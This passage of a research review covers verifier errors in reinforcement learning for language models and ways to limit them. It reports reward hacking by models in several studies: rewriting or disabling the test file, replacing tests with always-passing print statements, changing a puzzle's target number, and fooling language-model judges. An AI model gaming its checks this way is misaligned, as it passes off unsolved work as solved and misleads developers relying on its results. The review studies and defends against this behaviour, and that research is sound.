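In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy can learn an exploit from fine-tuning data instead of discovering it for itself. Their task is the Countdown number puzzle, presented as a solution file and a test file that checks the solution. A model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. The researchers left this loophole open on purpose, but they didn't write the examples of its use.

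OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 worked solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed its test as a training example, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept, or fewer than 200, were false positives that had passed by cheating.

Without this data, only two of eight models learned to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the data before reinforcement learning. These models almost never cheated at first, but several began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the researchers could only guess why.

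The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, which was one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found the loophole without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

In further tests with 2,000 examples, a larger share of cheating examples generally made small models start cheating sooner. But with 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 19% of puzzles, compared with 60% without fine-tuning. The honest examples may have helped it solve more puzzles, leaving less to gain by cheating.

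Khalifa and colleagues also report that models trained on the puzzle went on to exploit visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems not used in their training.

Helff and colleagues' results suggest that released models may carry similar habits. On 1,000 train puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that only the usual checker accepted, and GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models gave none.

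Helff and colleagues attribute this to RLVR, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open Olmo models provide firmer evidence, though the effect is small. Olmo-3 32B gave no such answers, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but more reinforcement learning, gave 13.

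## Ways to limit the damage from verifier errors

Developers can adjust the rewards to account for known error rates, improve the verifier, change how training uses its verdicts, or stop training before the damage grows. Which remedy helps depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error, and that only seven studies had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training.

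### Correcting the rewards for random errors

If a verifier's errors are random and developers know its error rates, they can choose new reward values that are right on average. Let f be the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, and suppose an accepted answer gets a reward of a and a rejected one gets b. Wrong answers should average 0 and correct answers should average 1:

$$f a + (1-f)\,b = 0, \qquad (1-m)\,a + m b = 1$$

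Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − f − m)(a − b) = 1. The first factor is Youden's J, so a − b = 1/J, and substituting this into the first equation gives

$$a = \frac{1-f}{J}, \qquad b = -\frac{f}{J}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of adjustment a backward correction. For the verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8, so an accepted answer now gets 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. Correct answers then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, as intended.

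The correction makes individual rewards noisier when J is small. For the verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is +5 for an accepted answer and −5 for a rejected one. The rewards still average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but it takes many answers to get close to those averages.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction avoids this problem and needs only the false negative rate, m. It aims to get the direction of the average update right, rather than the reward. One way to do this is to weight accepted answers by m and rejected ones by −(1 − m). Correct answers then have an average weight of (1 − m)m − m(1 − m) = 0, and wrong answers have an average weight of fm − (1 − f)(1 − m) = −J. The false positive rate, f, affects how strongly training pushes against wrong answers, but not the direction, and no weight is larger than 1.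 In their experiments, the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

One way to estimate the false negative rate during training is to have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. The survey also reports that, without correction, noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. When the false negatives depended on an answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

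### What the correction changes

GRPO's usual normalisation cancels the backward correction if developers apply the correction first. The correction subtracts f from the original reward and divides the result by J. Subtracting the group's mean then cancels the subtraction of f, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the division by J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore mainly uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with random errors.

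| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | | 65.7% | |
| 5%, 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

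The correction helped in every row but usually recovered only part of the loss. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. On the harder MATH benchmark, error rates of 30% and 40% lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.2.

In three rows of the results, the Llama model trained with the correction did better than the one trained without verifier errors. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But a perfect correction would only reproduce error-free training, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

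When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL coefficient by J. The uncorrected update points in the right direction on average, but the noise makes it too weak relative to the KL penalty. Developers might therefore get much of the benefit by adjusting the learning rate and KL coefficient. Gupta and Joshi add that the main experiments didn't use clipping, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points in a short test.

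The researchers also tried real reward models, whose error rates they first estimated on a fifth of the training problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

For ordinary GRPO, they also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divide by that instead. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two mathematics reward models. But they ran another version that corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By the argument above, that version is equivalent to no correction, yet its accuracy differed from the uncorrected run's by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other. Chance differences between runs could therefore be as large as the gains.

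### Why known error rates don't fix wrong labels

The corrections assume that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is correct, which isn't true when the answer key is wrong. Suppose J is 1 on nine problems out of ten, and the tenth has the wrong label from the earlier example, which gave a J of −0.375. The average J is 0.86. Dividing every advantage by 0.86 strengthens the push towards the wrong answer on the tenth problem by 16%.

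Knowing the error rates for that one problem wouldn't be enough either. The backward correction would give the labeled answer −1.67 and every other answer +1, because the verifier's verdicts don't distinguish the correct answer from the remaining wrong ones.

The forward correction didn't help in Zhu and Kang's experiments on such labels. Four other changes to the algorithm, including adaptive clipping and a method of choosing which prompts to train on, also did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the labels were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the labels worked.

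### Rechecking rejected answers

*TinyV* uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. It found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, most often written in a different language, format or notation from the key. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues combined rules with a language model judge. With the judge that the policy didn't exploit, this hybrid gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time.

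Rechecking also adds false positives, because the second model sees every wrong answer that the rules caught. Suppose the rules reject a share m of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. If the second model accepts a share c of the correct answers it sees and a share e of the wrong ones, J changes by

$$\Delta J = m c - e$$

Gupta and Joshi's error rates for MATH-500 give m = 10.4%, c = 83.8% and e = 33.6%. If the second model had the same error rates on rejected answers, rechecking would lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. To raise J, the second model would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers. On general science questions, where the rules may miss half the correct answers, the limit would be about 42%. Rechecking is therefore most useful where the rules miss the most correct answers. *TinyV* doesn't report its small model's false positive rate, and it leaves medicine, theorem proving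 and software engineering to future work.

Checking answers against rules first, and sending only the failures to a model judge, saves computation but doesn't protect the judge from exploitation. A meaningless answer fails the rules and goes to the judge, which is how Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge.

### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers, such as valid but incomplete test suites, are reliable only when they reject an answer. Xu and colleagues designed negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) for this case. It lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones.

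Lowering probabilities alone doesn't determine which answers become more likely, so the method has two safeguards. First, the push against a rejected answer y weakens as the answer becomes rarer than it was under the starting policy. Second, the push is proportional to the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If c of the G answers in a group passed, the push on each rejected answer's log-probability is proportional to

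$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where β, set to 0.1, controls how quickly the push fades. The second factor is 1 at the start of training and approaches 0 as the answer disappears. If every answer fails, c is 0 and the group has no effect, because nothing suggests what the policy should write instead.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming problems, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics. The verifier for programming used only the public tests (about two per problem on CodeContests, where the full suite has 12). For logic puzzles it checked only the format and basic constraints, and for mathematics the policy's own model looked for errors. On the main measure, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the smaller model averaged 52.9% with NOPO and 48.9% with GRPO across five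 benchmarks. The larger model averaged 52.1% with NOPO and 48.3% with GRPO.

The researchers trained and tested on the same problems for these results, though training never used the full tests or reference answers. The method also did well on new problems. After training on CodeContests, the smaller model solved an average of 29.5% of problems across three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% before training.

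The advantage depends on the number of attempts. The table shows the share of problems that the smaller model solved.

| Benchmark and attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests, 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests, 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
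| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

With a single attempt per problem, GRPO did better than NOPO on both benchmarks, and NOPO either barely improved on the starting model or did worse. Solving a problem once in 16 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right, and NOPO is meant for tasks that have no verifier reliable enough to do that.

Training with NOPO made passing the public tests a more reliable sign that a program was correct. On CodeContests, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6%, while training with GRPO increased it.

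NOPO needs a verifier that catches many failures. On olympiad mathematics, the self-check flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, and NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO for one model and 0.5 points below it for the other. The verifier's rejections also need to be correct, so NOPO would be a poor match for an answer checker that rejects correct answers because of their format. Long training can make the policy's answers increasingly random, so the researchers monitored this and kept a checkpoint from before it happened.

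### Holding a reward model in reserve

GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. A process reward model could provide one by scoring the steps in each answer, but policies readily exploit such models. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this risk by using the process reward model only when the main verifier rejects every answer. If the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, training is ordinary GRPO.

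This fallback applies to many prompts. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset, and one pass of GRPO lowered that share only to 39.9%.

When the fallback is active, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the answer. A step that looks good but is followed by poor steps therefore gets less credit than one that leads to further good steps. The method normalises these totals across the group and uses them as advantages for the tokens in each step.

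The researchers compared this with multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole answer, and tried both versions with and without the restriction. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with the main verifier alone had an average accuracy of 24.8% over six mathematics benchmarks, computed from the researchers' published scores.

| Use of the process reward model | On every prompt | Only when all answers fail |
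|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Both versions did worse than GRPO when they replaced the main verifier and better when they only supplemented it. Limiting the process reward model to a supplementary role therefore seems to matter more than how training uses its scores. The researchers also argue that normalisation makes exploitation harder, because a trick that raises every score equally gives no advantage. But ordinary GRPO has the same property, and models trained with it have still exploited their verifiers in other studies.

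VeriGate's reported improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain over GRPO was 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. The larger model's gain on AIME 2024 is one extra problem solved out of 30.

On a set of especially hard prompts, the policy trained with VeriGate solved no more problems than the one trained directly on the process reward model (1.6% against 1.7%). But a second process reward model scored the VeriGate policy's reasoning higher (0.14 against 0.03), which suggests that this policy had exploited the first model less.

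The method depends on the main verifier being right. If that verifier accepts one answer in a group where every answer is wrong, the method doesn't consult the process reward model, and GRPO gives the false positive a large advantage. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, and they note that the process reward model's biases can still affect training on prompts where every answer fails.

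### Penalizing an internal sign of shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) use the policy's internal activations to detect exploitation. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. At first the models rewrote the tests in ways that their own programs still failed. The models then went back to solving problems but rarely succeeded. After about 25 steps, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed.

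To find an internal sign of this behavior, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether they expressed taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's activations across the pairs to get a direction, then gave each answer a shortcut score, which measures how far its activations point in that direction. The score separated exploiting answers from others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. Comparable scores for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance.

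During training, the method compares shortcut scores within each group and lowers the reward of answers with above-average scores. Suppose a group contains two programs that rewrote the tests, one honest solution and one failure. In Wu and Tang's scheme, a program gets 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing. If the two exploits score one standard deviation above the group's average shortcut score and the others one below, a penalty of 2 points per standard deviation has this effect:

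| Program | Reward | Advantage | Reward after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit | 3.5 | +0.58 | 1.5 | −0.23 |
| Second exploit | 3.5 | +0.58 | 1.5 | −0.23 |
| Honest solution | 3.5 | +0.58 | 3.5 | +1.61 |
| Failure | 0.5 | −1.73 | 0.5 | −1.15 |

The method applies the penalty before GRPO normalises the rewards, so that the group's mean and standard deviation take it into account.

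Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered Phi-4-mini's exploitation rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers, without changing the rewards, lowered the exploitation rate only to 72.3%.

A quarter of the answers were still exploits. The penalty is based on comparing answers within a group, so it has little effect when they all exploit the tests to the same degree. Training against the score could also favor exploits that don't raise it. The method requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit, which they had deliberately made possible. They note that denying the model permission to edit the tests is generally simpler.

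Their experiments also suggest a simpler precaution: choosing problems the policy can sometimes solve without exploiting the tests. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to exploiting the tests, though the weaker Llama model did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models started exploiting the tests sooner.

### Repairing judges and test suites

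Developers can also repair the verifier itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so developers may have to repeat the process as the policy changes.

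An audit can identify which test suites most need repair. In the study of leaky Python tests, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. However, the leaky tests barely reduced the policy's accuracy in that study, so better tests may improve the accuracy of the reward more than they improve the policy.

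Repairing a test suite can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. A process that ran each repair in an isolated environment before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. A repaired test suite should therefore at least be run on known wrong programs, which should fail, and known correct ones, which should pass. Several different correct programs are better than one, since a test may check for a detail of the reference solution that the task doesn't require.

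### Early stopping and KL penalties

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, developers can stop near the peak. This requires no extra training, but the verifier reward keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another way to recognize it. They can have a trusted verifier score a small sample of answers at regular intervals.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a warning sign based on the assumption that an exploit usually takes less reasoning than an honest solution. It scores how little of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward, with a higher score meaning less is needed. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score rose sharply when the model began to exploit a loophole and fell during GRPO training without exploitation. The score would be less useful for detecting exploits that take as much reasoning as the task itself.

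A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards an exploit, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. A strong penalty can also lower accuracy, as Li and colleagues found in the version of their multiplication experiment where every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. Without a strong penalty, training nearly eliminated these accepted wrong answers, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With the KL coefficient raised to 0.3, the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed at its starting level, and accuracy reached only 82.1%.

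The penalty therefore helps if training would otherwise make accepted errors more common, and harms if training would make them rarer. Rad and colleagues' equations show that with random errors, the penalty also lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error dominates can't tell from the verifier reward whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty.

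### What to measure

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The first measurement can reveal common errors, such as rejected formats, before they waste training time. The second shows whether the policy has moved towards answers that the verifier misjudges. Starting rates alone can mislead. In *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, the one-sided tolerance made fewer errors but produced worse policies.

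Measuring a verifier's error rates can take thousands of trusted labels. Estimating a false positive rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 400 wrong answers. If the policy is right 90% of the time, developers have to label about 4,000 answers to get them. A random sample of that size has only a 33% chance of including a trigger that appears in one answer in 10,000. Developers therefore also need to search deliberately for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, starting with empty answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases.

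During training, they can track the true reward beside the verifier reward. With 0/1 rewards and a policy that is right a share p of the time, the difference between the averages is

$$\text{verifier reward} - \text{true reward} = f(1-p) - m p$$

The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a small gap between verifier reward and true reward doesn't guarantee an accurate verifier. If the policy is right half the time and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero even though the verifier misjudges 30% of all answers. A growing gap doesn't always indicate a problem either. If the policy learns to avoid a format that the verifier wrongly rejects, the verifier rejects a smaller share of correct answers, and the verifier reward rises faster than the true reward.

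Developers can resolve the ambiguity by counting accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers separately at each check. A falling score from the trusted verifier is a clearer warning than a growing gap between its score and the training verifier's, provided that the two verifiers don't share the same errors. Reading a sample of the accepted answers also helps, and is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy had fooled both judges.
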